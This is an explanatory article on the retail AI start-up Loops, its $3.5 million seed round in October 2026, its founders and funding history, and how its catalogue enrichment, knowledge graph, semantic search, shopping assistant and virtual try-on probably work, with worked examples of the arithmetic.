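# Loops and its $3.5 million seed round for retail AI

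## What did Loops announce, and what kind of company is it?

Loops, also known as Loops AI, is a start-up that sells artificial intelligence (AI) software to online retailers. On 12 October 2026 it announced that it had raised $3.5 million in a seed round, an early sale of a stake in a start-up, usually to pay for building the product and winning the first customers. The company began in Istanbul in 2025 and now has its headquarters in San Francisco. Its product is a single system that handles product search, shopping advice, customer service and virtual try-on, which shows shoppers AI-made pictures of themselves wearing or using a product. It also works on the retailer's catalogue, the records of each product's name, description, attributes, price and stock.

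Several unrelated companies have almost the same name as Loops. One of them, Loops.ai, sells software that looks for growth opportunities in a company's data. It raised a $14 million seed round in February 2026, as Tseitlin (2026) reported in *Loops.ai Launches With $14 Million Seed, Led by Scale Venture Partners*.

### The October 2026 announcement

*Loops raises $3.5m to build an AI operating system for retailers* (Ingham, 2026) lists five investors in the round: a16z speedrun, NTT Docomo, Connecticut Innovations, Alumni Ventures and Monday Capital. a16z speedrun is the programme through which Andreessen Horowitz, a large Californian venture capital firm, invests in very young companies. NTT Docomo is a Japanese mobile phone operator, and Connecticut Innovations is the venture investment arm of the US state of Connecticut. Alumni Ventures and Monday Capital are venture capital firms, and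 Monday Capital had already invested in Loops in 2025.

Loops said it would spend the money on product development, "customer deployment capacity" and international expansion. Deployment capacity most likely means staff, because the investor's profile of the company, a16z speedrun's *Loops AI*, describes software that comes with "hands-on deployment and continuous improvement". Each new retailer probably takes up a good deal of staff time. The expansion is to begin in Japan, according to *İlker Selim Zorluoğlu* (Gün, 2026), a report for the Turkish news outlet Habertürk.

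The coverage leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the deal. Neither Ingham nor Salivio (2026), in *Loops raises USD $3.5 million for commerce AI push*, names a lead investor, who usually negotiates the price and invests the most. Neither gives the valuation, the size of the investors' stake, or how the money will be split among the three uses. The Turkish technology press picked up the story four days later. Webrazzi's *Loops AI, a16z Speedrun ve NTT'nin katıldığı turda 3,5 milyon dolar yatırım* (2026) names two of the same five participating firms in its headline and lists all five, but it doesn't identify a lead investor either.

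How highly the investors valued Loops depends on the size of their stake. A 10% stake for $3.5 million would value the company at $35 million, while a 25% stake would value it at $14 million.

Ingham's and Salivio's reports also contain the same quotations and figures, including the company's own caveat about one of its results. It seems best to treat both reports as coming from one source, Loops.

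Loops reported more than 70 "customers and pilots". A pilot is a limited trial that a possible customer runs before deciding whether to buy. Because the figure combines trials with paying customers, the number of retailers that pay is unknown. In December 2025 the company had claimed "over 50 brands", but the two counts may not measure the same thing, so they are a poor guide to growth. Loops also said that 64% of its pilots had turned into paying customers, but the reports do not give the number of pilots.

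Fareed Mosavat, an investment partner at a16z speedrun, praised this "pilot conversion" in the announcement. It is different from the conversion rate, which is the share of shopping sessions that end in a purchase. Loops also made a claim about the conversion rate at the Turkish supermarket chain A101, based on a comparison in which shoppers were not randomly assigned to use the tool.

### From Loop Smart to Loops

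Loops traces its origin to a failed purchase. In the version it told in October 2026, İlker Selim Zorluoğlu was in Bali with his co-founder, Ari Nazir, and wanted to order a present for his two-year-old daughter. He messaged the retailer, waited hours for a reply and gave up. Nazir then built the first prototype in a weekend.

In an older version, told in Shmulyan's *Weekend hack to six-figure ARR* (2025), Zorluoğlu asked about a shirt for himself and waited days for a reply. The two men then built the prototype together and took it to the same retailer, which agreed to try it. Shmulyan wrote the profile for Every, which sells payroll and bookkeeping services to start-ups, and it is closer to promotion than to reporting. The differences between the versions are minor, and founders do polish such stories. In both, a shop did not answer a question in time, which is more informative than the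 differences because the first product addressed customer service.

The company was then called Loop Smart and sold an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent drew on a business's handbooks, product guides, shipping policies and past support questions to answer shoppers before and after a purchase. Shmulyan wrote that six weeks after the launch, Loop Smart had dozens of active customers and six figures of annual recurring revenue (ARR).

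ARR is the yearly value of the subscriptions a company holds at a given moment. It can therefore be much higher than the money received so far. For example, a company that had $100,000 of ARR from its first day would have earned about $11,500 after six weeks. Nazir's page on the site of his investor, a16z speedrun (*Ari Nazir*), gives a later figure of more than $500,000. The page is undated, and neither Ingham nor Salivio reports ARR for October 2026.

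Tech.eu's funding database entry, *Loop Smart*, records a seed round of €345,340 on 9 July 2025 from Mantra, Monday Capital and US angel investors. *Türkiye’den Silikon Vadisi’ne* (2025), a Turkish press report from that September, puts the first round at $400,000, about the same sum at the exchange rate of the time. By September the company was using the name Loops AI. It had also won a place in Launch Accelerator, the investor Jason Calacanis's Silicon Valley programme, which came with an investment of unstated size.

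The a16z speedrun investment followed in December 2025. The company's press release, *a16z Speedrun Invests in Loops AI* (Business Wire), gives no amount, and *Turkish startup Loops AI secures investment from a16z Speedrun* (Sultanli, 2025) noted that the financial details were still undisclosed. The programme generally offers start-ups a first cheque of up to $1 million, according to its page *Your first believers*, but Loops may have had different terms.

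It is unclear whether the $3.5 million of October 2026 includes that December cheque. a16z speedrun is listed as a backer both times. It may have invested twice, or Loops may have counted the earlier sum in the later total, as start-ups sometimes do when an early investment turns into shares at the next round. If the cheque was for the full $1 million and Loops counted it, the new money is at most $2.5 million.

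VCBacked's *Loops AI* (2026) is weak evidence on whether the $3.5 million includes earlier funding. It gives $3.5 million as the total that the company has ever raised, which would include all the earlier money. But it shows no earlier rounds, not even the July 2025 round that Tech.eu recorded. Its list of investors also omits Monday Capital and includes Sahin Boydas, whom Ingham and Salivio do not mention. The "total" is probably just the latest round.

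The date of the move to San Francisco is also unclear. Tech.eu places Loop Smart in Istanbul. The December 2025 release has an Istanbul dateline but describes a company with headquarters in the US and operations in Türkiye, the Middle East and North Africa. By October 2026 Ingham and Salivio were calling it a San Francisco company, while Gün, writing for Turkish readers, called it Turkish. Both descriptions have some basis, since most of the October investors are American and the customers Gün names (the fashion label Mavi, A101 Ekstra and the department store chain Boyner) are all Turkish.

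### Why sources count two, three or four founders

The a16z speedrun profile lists four people. Ari Nazir is chief executive, and Yusuf Bahadır is chief technology officer. İlker Selim Zorluoğlu is president; in September 2025 he was chief operating officer. Hakan Baş is listed only as a co-founder. He earlier co-founded Peak Games, a games company that Zynga bought for $1.8 billion, according to a16z speedrun's *Hakan Bas*.

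Other accounts name fewer founders. Shmulyan and Salivio name only Nazir and Zorluoğlu. Sultanli adds Bahadır, and the December 2025 release also lists him as a co-founder. None of these sources explains the difference. Articles that retell the Bali story probably name only Nazir and Zorluoğlu because they are the two men in it. Bahadır was the company's spokesman when a16z speedrun invested, and reports from that month include him.

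It is less clear when Baş joined, because press accounts of the December investment and the October round do not mention him. He may have been involved from the beginning and stayed out of the publicity. He may also have joined later, since "co-founder" has no fixed legal meaning and a company can give the title to someone who arrives after the start.

### From sales agents to an "operating system"

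Loops has described itself in several ways in little more than a year. In July 2025 it made AI agents for customer support, business analysis and sales, and was adapting its support agent for hotel concierges. The Turkish report from September 2025 lists its fields as e-commerce, tourism, logistics and finance.

By December 2025 the company had settled on "autonomous agents for e-commerce". In its release, it announced an era of "agentic commerce", in which AI agents do the work of sales, service and marketing staff. The agents would recommend products, help with checkout and follow up after purchase, on the retailer's website or on WhatsApp. Bahadır contrasted them with websites that only respond to clicks.

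The next change in Loops's tagline is visible on the site of its investor, a16z speedrun. The page *Yusuf Bahadir* still shows an older tagline, "Agentic AI for commerce", and lists a staff of 12. The main company profile now uses "AI native operating systems for commerce" and lists 21 employees. The October 2026 announcement also used the "operating system" wording, and the Agile Brand Guide published it that day as *Loops raises $3.5M to build the AI operating system for commerce* (2026).

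Bahadır had already used the phrase before October, calling agentic commerce "a new operating system for brands" in the December release, though only in a closing quotation. The agent was the whole product in 2025, but the 2026 description presents it as one of several components, alongside search, virtual try-on and a tool that rewrites product records. Loops seems to offer more functions than before, so the new label is more than a change of slogan, though the descriptions all come from Loops or its backers.

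Loops uses "operating system" in a narrow sense, for a platform whose search, shopping assistant and other functions all draw on the same information. According to Ingham, this information consists of product knowledge, business context and data about the customer's journey. Separate products would each hold only part of it. The term is misleading if taken literally, because a computer's operating system manages the machine and gives every other program access to memory, files and devices, and Loops does nothing like this for a shop. The a16z speedrun profile says that Loops "integrates with existing commerce stacks", so a retailer keeps the software it already has and could presumably remove Loops and go on trading.

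Zorluoğlu said in October that the same architecture could eventually become an "AI operating layer" for industries beyond retail, and Loops has named financial services and energy. This is partly a return to an older plan, since the company was pursuing hotels, logistics and finance in 2025 before it narrowed its pitch to commerce. The December release still listed the hotel brands Radisson Collection and Mövenpick among its customers.

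## How does the Loops system work?

Loops and its investors have described what each part of the system is for, but they have said little about the models and methods behind it. Engineers generally handle these tasks in a few well-known ways. A shopper's request for "something light to wear to a beach wedding" involves most of them. The shop needs a usable record of a suitable dress, a search engine that connects the request to that record, an assistant that can answer questions, and perhaps a picture of the shopper in the dress. The clothing shop, products and numbers in the following example are imaginary.

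### Product enrichment

The shop sells a sky-blue dress that would suit the occasion, but the record came from a supplier and contains little more than a warehouse needs. Product enrichment means filling the gaps in such records and rewriting them so that people and software can use them. The record might change like this:

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | DRS 4471 SKY | Sky-blue sleeveless linen midi dress |
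| Description | Women's dress. New season. | A loose, sleeveless dress in lightweight linen that ends below the knee |
| Material | (empty) | Linen |
| Season | (empty) | Summer |
| Occasions | (empty) | Beach wedding, garden party, holiday |
| Price | $89 | $89 |
| Stock | 6 in S, 8 in M | 6 in S, 8 in M |

A language model can do most of this work. The enrichment software gives the model the old record, the supplier's documents, the photographs, and a list of fields with the permitted values for each. The model returns a completed record. The process excludes price and stock because they change constantly and come from the retailer's own systems.

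According to Ingham, Loops's tool rewrites descriptions, attributes and other catalogue data so that both customers and AI systems can read them. The a16z speedrun profile adds that the improved information goes to marketplaces, the large sites where many retailers sell. Neither account explains where the tool gets missing facts or whether the retailer approves the changes.

Enrichment may not be part of every Loops product. The company sells an app for Shopify, whose software runs online shops for many smaller retailers. The app's page in Shopify's store, *Loops AI: Search & Chat Agent*, lists search, chat, recommendations and sales statistics, but not enrichment or virtual try-on. The app requests permission to edit products, so it could change product records. Loops may offer enrichment and virtual try-on only to retailers it works with directly.

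Some values in an enriched record are more reliable than others. A photograph shows that the dress is blue and sleeveless, but it isn't enough to identify the fabric, because polyester can look very much like linen. The list of occasions is a matter of judgement, and two experienced shop assistants might disagree about it.

Suppose the supplier's documents omit the fabric of a polyester dress, and the model fills in "linen" based on the photograph. The search engine then ranks the dress highly for shoppers who want something light, and shows it to a shopper who filters for linen. The assistant tells her that the fabric stays cool in hot weather. If the retailer also sells through a marketplace, the false claim appears there too. Virtual try-on is the step least likely to pass on the error, since it works mainly from the photograph. Later checks will probably miss the mistake, because a common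 safeguard is to compare the assistant's answers with the catalogue, which contains the same error.

Even a low error rate produces many false values in a large catalogue. If a model fills ten fields for each of 20,000 products and gets 2% of the values wrong, the catalogue gains 4,000 false values. If the errors are independent, about 18% of the products have at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18).

A retailer can limit the damage from wrong values by storing the origin of each value, leaving a field empty when no document supports an answer, and having a person approve the values where an error could do the most harm. Those include fabric and measurements for a clothing shop, and would include allergens for a supermarket such as A101, since a wrong allergen entry could make someone ill.

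The public descriptions of Loops don't mention such a check, though the staff who set up the software for each retailer may well carry one out. Time could be a constraint, because Loops said in its December 2025 release on Business Wire that brands could go live in under seven days. At one minute per record, one person would need about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to review 20,000 records, so a full human review of a large catalogue within a week would take a sizeable team. However, the seven days may refer only to the agents Loops was selling at the time, and a retailer could check a sample or just the riskiest fields.

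### The knowledge graph

Enrichment improves each record separately. A knowledge graph goes further by storing data as things and the relations between them. *Loops AI 3,5 milyon dolar yatırım aldı* (Küstür, 2026), a report for the Turkish technology site Teknoblog, cites a statement by NTT DOCOMO Ventures, NTT Docomo's venture capital arm. According to the statement, Loops turns a brand's catalogue into a knowledge graph that AI can process, and natural-language search and conversational customer support build on that graph.

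This is the most specific technical claim in the coverage of the round. It comes from an investor, who presumably learned it from Loops.

A graph for the imaginary shop might contain these statements:

- dress 4471 → made of → linen
- linen → has property → breathable
- dress 4471 → suits → beach wedding
- beach wedding → usually has → warm weather
- sandals 210 → go with → dress 4471
- wedding guest → usually avoids → white

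Software can follow the links from one statement to the next. It can go from "beach wedding" to warm weather, then breathable fabrics, then linen and finally every linen product in the shop, including those nobody has labelled for weddings. The shop only has to record once that linen is breathable. The rule about white lets the software move a white linen dress down the list, even though it matches the words of the request as well as the blue one does. The assistant can use the link to the sandals to suggest them next.

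The statements can come from existing product records, descriptions that a language model extracts them from, rules written by staff, and purchase histories that show which products people buy together. A graph that stores a checkable fact, such as "made of linen", in the same form as an opinion, such as "suits a beach wedding", makes them look equally reliable. A mistake can also affect more products than it would in a table. If someone records that viscose is waterproof, every viscose product in the shop inherits the error.

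Companies use "knowledge graph" loosely, for anything from a large, carefully maintained database of relations to an ordinary product table with extra tags. Küstür doesn't make clear which of these Loops builds, and he doesn't give the graph's size or list its relations. On a16z speedrun's site, chief executive Ari Nazir more vaguely describes "a semantic intelligence and orchestration layer" for search and conversation. "Semantic intelligence" probably covers the graph and the search by meaning. "Orchestration" usually refers to software that decides which component should handle each request and passes information between components.

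### Why keyword search misses the dress

Many online shops still search by keyword. The software keeps an index, like the one at the back of a book, that lists which products have each word in their records. When a shopper types a request, the software looks up its words and scores each product by the ones that appear in its record.

Rare words usually get more weight. One common scheme sets a word's weight to the natural logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of products in the catalogue and n is the number whose records contain the word. In a catalogue of 10,000 products, "light" might occur in 1,000 records and "wedding" in only 20. Their weights would be about 2.3 and 6.2.

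The original record of the dress contains none of the words "light", "beach" and "wedding", so the dress scores zero. The results show light grey trousers, beach towels and wedding veils instead. The veils rank above the trousers because "wedding" is the rarer word. A shopper can avoid this by choosing "dresses", then "summer", then "linen" from a set of filters, but she has to translate her request into the shop's categories. The filters also fail if the season and material fields are empty.

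Enrichment alone would fix this search, because the new record contains the words "beach wedding". But keyword search would still miss the dress if the shopper asked for "an outfit for a seaside ceremony", since no record can contain every phrase people might use. A retailer that introduces enrichment and a new search engine at the same time can't easily tell which one improved the results.

### How semantic search finds it

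Semantic search matches the meaning of a request as well as its words. Loops offers it under that name in its Shopify app. Ingham reports that Loops says its search brings up products "without relying on keywords or filters". Customers of the fashion label Mavi can use it to search by style, occasion or fit.

The usual method begins with a model that turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Engineers train the model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a search and the product the shopper then bought, and on pairs that don't. Training adjusts the model until matching texts get similar numbers and unrelated texts get different ones. "Seaside" and "beach" end up with similar numbers because people use them in similar ways, so nobody has to write a rule linking them.

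A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which don't correspond to anything a person could name. Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, they measure how formal, summery and sporty something is, each from 0 to 1. The request for the beach wedding gets (0.8, 0.9, 0.0), the linen dress (0.7, 0.9, 0.1) and a pair of running shorts (0.0, 0.8, 0.9).

The search engine then compares the request with each product, often by cosine similarity. For a request q and a product p, the formula is:

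cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃) / (√(q₁² + q₂² + q₃²) × √(p₁² + p₂² + p₃²))

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom line treats each list as an arrow in space and divides by the arrows' lengths, so that only their directions count. With scales that never go below zero, the result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when the request and the product have nothing in common.

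For the dress, the top line is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.0 × 0.1 = 1.37. The lengths are √1.45 ≈ 1.204 and √1.31 ≈ 1.145, which multiply to about 1.378, so the similarity is 1.37 / 1.378 ≈ 0.99. For the shorts, the top line is only 0.72, because the request scores zero on the sporty scale and the shorts score zero on the formal one. Dividing by the product of the lengths, 1.45, gives a similarity of about 0.50. The table adds a woollen dinner suit for comparison.

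| Item | Formal | Summer | Sporty | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | |
| Linen dress | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Woollen dinner suit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.74 |
| Running shorts | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

The suit ranks second, which makes sense for a wedding but not for a beach in July. If the shop had no linen dress, the suit would come first. Some product is always the nearest one, so semantic search tends to return something even when the shop sells nothing suitable. An engineer can set a minimum score, but the right minimum varies between models and often between kinds of request.

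The method is fast because the software can calculate the embeddings of all the products in advance. When a shopper searches, it only has to calculate an embedding for the request. If a product's record changes, the software has to recalculate that product's embedding. The quality of the record matters here too, because the embedding is based on it. The dress's original text, "Women's dress. New season.", would produce an embedding that fits almost any dress in the shop. If the record wrongly includes the word "linen", the embedding will contain that mistake in every search.

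### Filters, keywords and hard cases

Searching by similarity of meaning doesn't reliably account for price or stock. A dress for $89 and the same dress for $890 have almost identical descriptions, and an embedding made last week doesn't reflect this morning's sales. If the shopper adds "under $100, in a medium", the software should remove every product that doesn't meet both conditions.

If the engine ranks products by similarity before applying conditions such as stock and price, it can miss suitable ones. For example, if it takes the 50 most similar products and 45 are sold out or too expensive, the shopper sees only five results, although the shop may have dozens of other suitable products further down the list. Applying the conditions first avoids this but makes the search more complicated.

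Loops says its search doesn't rely on filters, which probably means that shoppers don't have to click on them. The software would still have to apply filter conditions behind the scenes. Glood.ai, which sells recommendation software to shops, hosts what looks like a copy of an earlier Shopify page for the Loops app, *Loops AI: Live Chatbot*. The page advertises "real-time product sync" for stock and prices, the information needed to apply such conditions.

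Embedding search also handles exact product names poorly. Someone who needs a K-450 printer cartridge can't use a K-451, but the two descriptions differ by one character and may get nearly the same embedding. Keyword search handles this case well, so many search engines run both methods and merge the two lists. One simple way to merge them, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each product 1/(60 + r) points for its position r on each list and adds up the points.

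If the linen dress ranks 1st by meaning and 30th by keyword, its score is 1/61 + 1/90 ≈ 0.0275. A beach towel that ranks 1st by keyword and 200th by meaning scores lower, at 1/61 + 1/260 ≈ 0.0202. But a linen shirt that ranks 5th on both lists beats them both, with 2/65 ≈ 0.0308. The method gives higher scores to items that rank well on both lists, which is usually sensible but occasionally pushes the best answer down. None of the public accounts explains whether Loops combines the two methods this way.

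Negation also causes trouble. "A dress without sleeves" and "a dress with sleeves" share most of their words and the same subject, so their embeddings can be very close. A common remedy is to have a language model translate the request into conditions, such as "sleeves: none" or "colour: not white", before the search begins. This works only if the sleeves field is filled in, so it depends on the quality of the enrichment. The translation step can also help with "light", which could refer to weight or colour. Some systems add another model that examines the request and each product together. This would take too long for a whole catalogue, so engineers normally use it only on the top few dozen results.

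Turkish and Japanese both complicate keyword search for Loops. Turkish adds endings to words, so "düğün" (wedding) becomes "düğünde" (at the wedding) or "düğüne" (to the wedding), and a simple keyword index treats the three as unrelated. Loops plans to expand first to Japan, and Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so software has to identify where each word begins and ends before it can build an index. Embedding models trained on many languages avoid some of these problems, but the keyword half of a combined search would need separate work and separate quality tests for Japan. The Shopify app's page currently lists Turkish and English, though this may describe only the app's menus.

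### The shopping assistant

The shopper finds the dress and asks, "Will it reach me by Friday, and can I send it back if it's too tight?" A shopping assistant is an AI program that answers such questions and suggests products in conversation. A language model on its own would write a fluent reply from general patterns in its training data, without access to this shop's delivery times or returns policy. Engineers therefore have the software look up the relevant facts first and give them to the model with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

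For this question the software might proceed as follows:

1. It identifies two topics, delivery and returns, and works out from the earlier conversation that "it" means dress 4471.
2. It searches the shop's documents for the passages on delivery times and returns, often with the same kind of embeddings that product search uses.
3. It asks the stock system whether a medium is available and where the nearest one is.
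4. It sends the question, the passages and the stock information to the language model, with an instruction to answer only from them.
5. It shows the answer to the shopper, sometimes after another check that the documents support each statement.

Each step can fail separately. The search may find last year's returns policy, or the general policy when the dress is in a sale with different rules. The model may add a detail that isn't in any of the passages. When the search finds nothing, a badly designed assistant still gives an answer that looks correct. The law partly determines who pays when a customer relies on a wrong answer.

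According to its Shopify page, the Loops app answers questions about products, sizes and shipping at any hour, and recommends other products to increase the value of each order. According to an earlier version of the page, reproduced by Glood.ai, the app could also add the shop's campaigns and discounts to conversations automatically. Helping shoppers can conflict with selling to them. A shopper who asks for the lightest dress may be shown the one in this week's campaign, and she can't tell whether the app suggested it because it is the lightest or because the shop is promoting it.

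#### Moving between the website and WhatsApp

The shopper may leave the website and continue on her phone. Ingham reports that Loops's assistant "carries service conversations across connected channels". The Shopify page lists WhatsApp, Live Chat, the Turkish marketplace Trendyol and several kinds of shop software among the services the app works with.

To continue a conversation this way, the system has to recognise the same person on the website and on WhatsApp. On the website it may have only a browser cookie, while on WhatsApp it has a phone number. The shopper can connect the two, for instance by logging in, giving an order number or following a link from the website that contains a code for her conversation. The system can then load a short summary, such as "beach wedding, size M, under $100, considering dress 4471". Without the connection, the assistant has to start over. A wrong connection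 is worse because it could show one customer's order to another.

"Across connected channels" could mean that a single conversation follows the shopper in this way, or only that the same assistant is available in each place, which is much easier to build.

#### Passing a conversation to staff

A well-run assistant hands some conversations to staff. Typical triggers are a direct request for a person, a complaint, a large refund, or two or three failed attempts at the same question. The staff member should receive the conversation so far and the order details, so the customer doesn't have to repeat everything.

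Loops's public material gives few details of how this works. On its older Shopify page, Loops advertises tools for teams and a shared helpdesk with "multi-agent support", where "agent" probably means a human member of staff. Loops also promises to reduce the number of conversations that reach staff, but the page doesn't explain when the software passes a conversation to them or what the customer sees while waiting.

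The app's cheapest plan includes 500 AI replies a month. If a conversation about a wedding outfit takes eight replies, this covers about 62 conversations. The page doesn't explain whether customers after that are passed to a person, get AI replies at an extra charge to the shop, or get no answer.

#### How often does it get things right?

Loops has published one accuracy figure for its agents. In its December 2025 release on Business Wire, the company claimed "up to 99%+ intent recognition accuracy" across more than a million customer interactions. It did not give the method, describe the test or state the number of categories.

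In customer service software, intent recognition normally means sorting a message into a category such as "returns", "order status" or "product question". An assistant can correctly sort a message under "returns" and still quote the wrong policy. "Up to 99%" suggests that 99% was the best of several results, perhaps for one retailer or one type of question. Even if the assistant achieved 99% everywhere, it would misread 10,000 messages in a million interactions.

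A correct answer requires several steps to go right, so a high score on the first step is weak evidence that the whole answer is correct. Suppose the software identifies the topic correctly 99% of the time and succeeds 95% of the time at each of four further steps: finding the right documents, checking the stock, applying the policy and writing the reply. If the failures are independent, the whole answer is right in 0.99 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of cases. The 95% is an assumption, not an estimate for Loops, whose real figures could be much better.

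Researchers usually judge assistants like this by the outcome of a whole task. They give the assistant a set of shop rules, access to a test database and a simulated customer who wants, say, to exchange a dress for another size. At the end they check whether the database contains the right exchange and whether the assistant broke any rules. Good tests repeat each task several times, because language models don't always give the same answer. If each attempt is independent, an assistant that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 43% chance of getting eight in a row right (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). A retailer could run such a test on Loops during a pilot, using its own policies and real customer questions.

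The release also claimed that the agents beat older chatbots "by a wide margin" on deflection, the share of enquiries that never reach staff. Deflection mainly measures cost. It counts customers who give up and shop elsewhere as well as those who get a good answer.

### Virtual try-on

Virtual try-on is meant to let the shopper see herself in the dress. Loops listed "visual shopping" among its plans in December 2025. Ingham and Salivio don't mention try-on when they describe what A101 and Mavi use Loops for. It is unclear how many retailers use try-on.

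Recent try-on tools mostly use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise, or random speckle. Engineers train the model by adding noise to photographs and having it recover the originals. To make a try-on picture, the software takes a photograph of the shopper and one of a dress. It locates her body, arms and pose, and blanks out the clothes she is wearing. The model then fills the blank area with noise and removes it in many small steps. The dress photograph and the shopper's pose guide each step, so the fabric, neckline and folds gradually appear in the right places.

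The result can look convincing because the model has processed a great many pictures of people in clothes. It reproduces how a dress usually looks on a body in that pose, but doesn't normally calculate whether the specific dress would close around that person's waist.

Most of the information needed for such a calculation is missing. An ordinary photograph has no reliable scale, so a person 160 cm tall and one 180 cm tall can fill the frame in the same way. The shop probably uses the same photographs of the dress for every size. Unless the tool also takes in measurements, the shopper will see much the same picture whether she chooses a small or a large.

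Suppose the medium measures 74 cm around the waist and the shopper measures 78 cm. Linen hardly stretches, so the dress won't close, but the picture will show it fitting well. To judge fit, the software would need to know the garment's measurements in each size, the shopper's measurements and how far the fabric stretches. Some retailers recommend sizes from this information, or from records of which sizes similar customers kept and returned. These methods are separate from the picture, and Loops hasn't said whether it offers them.

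The word "fit" is also confusing because it has two meanings. When Mavi's customers search by fit, they most likely mean the cut, such as slim or straight, which a catalogue can record. Whether a pair of slim jeans fits a particular person also depends on her body.

The model may also get details wrong. If the shop's photographs show only the front of a garment, the model has to fill in the back. It can alter a pattern, remove a seam or change the garment's colour to match the light in the shopper's photograph. The picture can still help the shopper decide whether she likes the colour and style on herself, but she needs measurements to choose a size.

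If she decides to buy, the assistant may also help her at the checkout, a task Loops listed for its agents in 2025. It could put the right size in the basket, apply a discount code or answer a last question about payment. The software should check the stock again at this point, because someone else may have bought the last medium during the conversation.

### What customers' questions reveal about the catalogue

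Loops claims that the parts of its system improve one another. As Ingham describes it, better catalogue data improves search, search gives the assistant context, and customers' conversations show where product information is weak. The first link follows from how search works, because it can't match a dress to a query using details missing from the dress's record. The second is also straightforward, since an assistant with access to a shopper's search for a beach wedding already has that context. Using conversations to find weak product information would take more work.

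Suppose 40 shoppers in a month ask whether the blue dress is see-through, and its record doesn't mention a lining. The software can save the questions the assistant failed to answer, group those with similar embeddings and count them for each product. It then reports that the dress's record needs information about its lining. After someone adds the fact, the software updates the embedding, and the assistant can answer the next shopper who asks.

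The questions show what information is missing, but someone still has to find it by looking at the dress or asking the supplier. If a language model fills in a plausible guess instead, the 40 questions that previously went unanswered will get confident answers that may be false.

Failed searches also need interpretation. If many people search for beach wedding clothes and buy nothing, the shop may have suitable products that are poorly described in its records. It may just as well have no suitable products, in which case it would need to order some, and better descriptions wouldn't help. The prices could also be too high. A person who knows the stock can usually identify the reason more easily than software that has only the records.

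Popular products will benefit most, because shoppers ask about products they can find, and those questions improve the products' records. A dress with an empty record stays on page nine of the results, where nobody asks about it. To fill in that record, the retailer has to look for empty fields directly instead of waiting for customers to complain.

The feedback is also weak at catching invented attributes. If a page wrongly says a dress is linen, few shoppers will ask what it is made of. Customers are more likely to discover the mistake after the purchase, when they read the label and return the dress as "not as described". Learning from returns and complaints would catch more of these errors than learning only from questions asked before the sale. Loops's agents also handle customers after a purchase, so the company may have this information, but it mentions only conversations when describing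 the feedback.

In its 2025 Business Wire release, Loops made the broader claim that its "multi-model architecture" "continuously learns from brand data and customer behavior". Systems with these functions normally use several models, because embeddings, conversation and pictures need different ones. "Continuously learns" could mean that Loops regularly retrains its models, or that the system looks up newer records while the models stay the same, which costs less and is easier to undo. People may also do part of the work during the hands-on deployment that comes with the software.

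The same release announced an "Agentic Network", a shared layer that would let different brands' agents learn from one another while keeping each brand's data private. If shoppers at one fashion retailer kept asking about linings, another could add a field for them before its own customers asked. Ingham and Salivio don't mention the network in their reports on the October round, so Loops may have dropped it, renamed it or not yet built it.

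A retailer could test the feedback claim fairly cheaply by taking the products with the most unanswered questions, correcting the records of a random half and leaving the others alone for a month. If the feedback works, the number of unanswered questions per thousand visits should fall further for the corrected half. The retailer should also check a sample of the new entries against the products, because an assistant that makes up its answers would leave few questions unanswered too.

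## Is one AI system better for a retailer than several tools?

Loops argues that retailers buy one AI product for search, another for shoppers' questions and others for product descriptions and virtual try-on, and then have to connect them all. As Ingham reports, Loops's president, İlker Selim Zorluoğlu, thinks it is a mistake to buy several AI products that "each understand one slice of the customer". He recommends a single system that covers the catalogue, the business and the shopper's aim.

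He argues that with one system, a retailer has fewer connections to maintain, and search, the assistant and the other functions all work from the same facts about products and customers. He also argues that an improvement in one function helps the rest.

### Fewer connections to maintain

Suppose a shop has five separate AI tools, for enrichment, search, shopping advice, customer service and try-on. If every tool exchanges data with every other, each has four links. Each link joins two tools, so the total is 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. If the five functions connect to a shared layer instead, they need only five links. For n tools, the total is n(n − 1)/2 with direct links and n with a shared layer.

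| Number of tools | Links if every pair exchanges data | Links to a shared layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |

The shared layer reduces the number of links only when a retailer has more than three tools. It's unclear how many retailers do, because no recent survey seems to have counted the AI tools each one uses. The nearest evidence is a 2025 survey by Amperity, which sells software for combining customer data. According to RetailBoss, it covered 1,000 professionals in marketing, IT, data and management. Tech Brew (2025) reported that only 43% said their organisations used AI in customer-facing applications. That share has probably grown since, but many retailers may still have few such tools to connect.

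A shop with five tools rarely needs all ten possible links between them. Try-on and customer service have little to exchange. Enrichment software can save its work in the shop's catalogue, where the search engine can read it without a direct link. Three direct links might be enough: one to pass the shopper's search to the assistant, one to pass conversations to customer service, and one to report unanswered questions to the enrichment tool.

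The AI functions also need connections to the shop's own software. The Loops app's page in Shopify's store, for example, lists access to stock, orders and the checkout page. In a plausible arrangement, all five separate tools connect to the catalogue and stock system, the assistant and customer service connect to the order system, and customer service also connects to the payment system for refunds. This makes eight connections, or eleven with the three direct links. A shared layer needs eight links, five internal and three to the shop's software. It saves three links out of eleven, compared with five out of ten in the simple version.

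This count may understate the work saved for the retailer's own staff, because Loops would maintain the five internal links and staff would have only three connections to watch. The retailer still pays for that maintenance through its subscription.

The work per connection also varies widely. A small shop on Shopify can install an app with ready-made connections, but large retailers often run custom software. *Success Through Collaboration*, an undated page about customers of the AI search supplier Wawlabs, describes "technical complexities" in connecting Wawlabs' tools to the supermarket chain A101's own systems. For a retailer like A101, replacing eight difficult connections with three could save months of work.

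Patchworks, which sells software for connecting retail systems, sponsored a recent OnePoll survey of 200 UK retail decision-makers. The Retail Bulletin reports that 48% of the retailers lose more than £50,000 a year because of poor integration between their systems, and one in ten lose more than £1 million. ChannelX's *Retailers stuck in rebuild loop as 31% cling to custom integrations* (2026) reports that 31% depend on custom-built connections and 13% use a subscription service like the one Patchworks sells.

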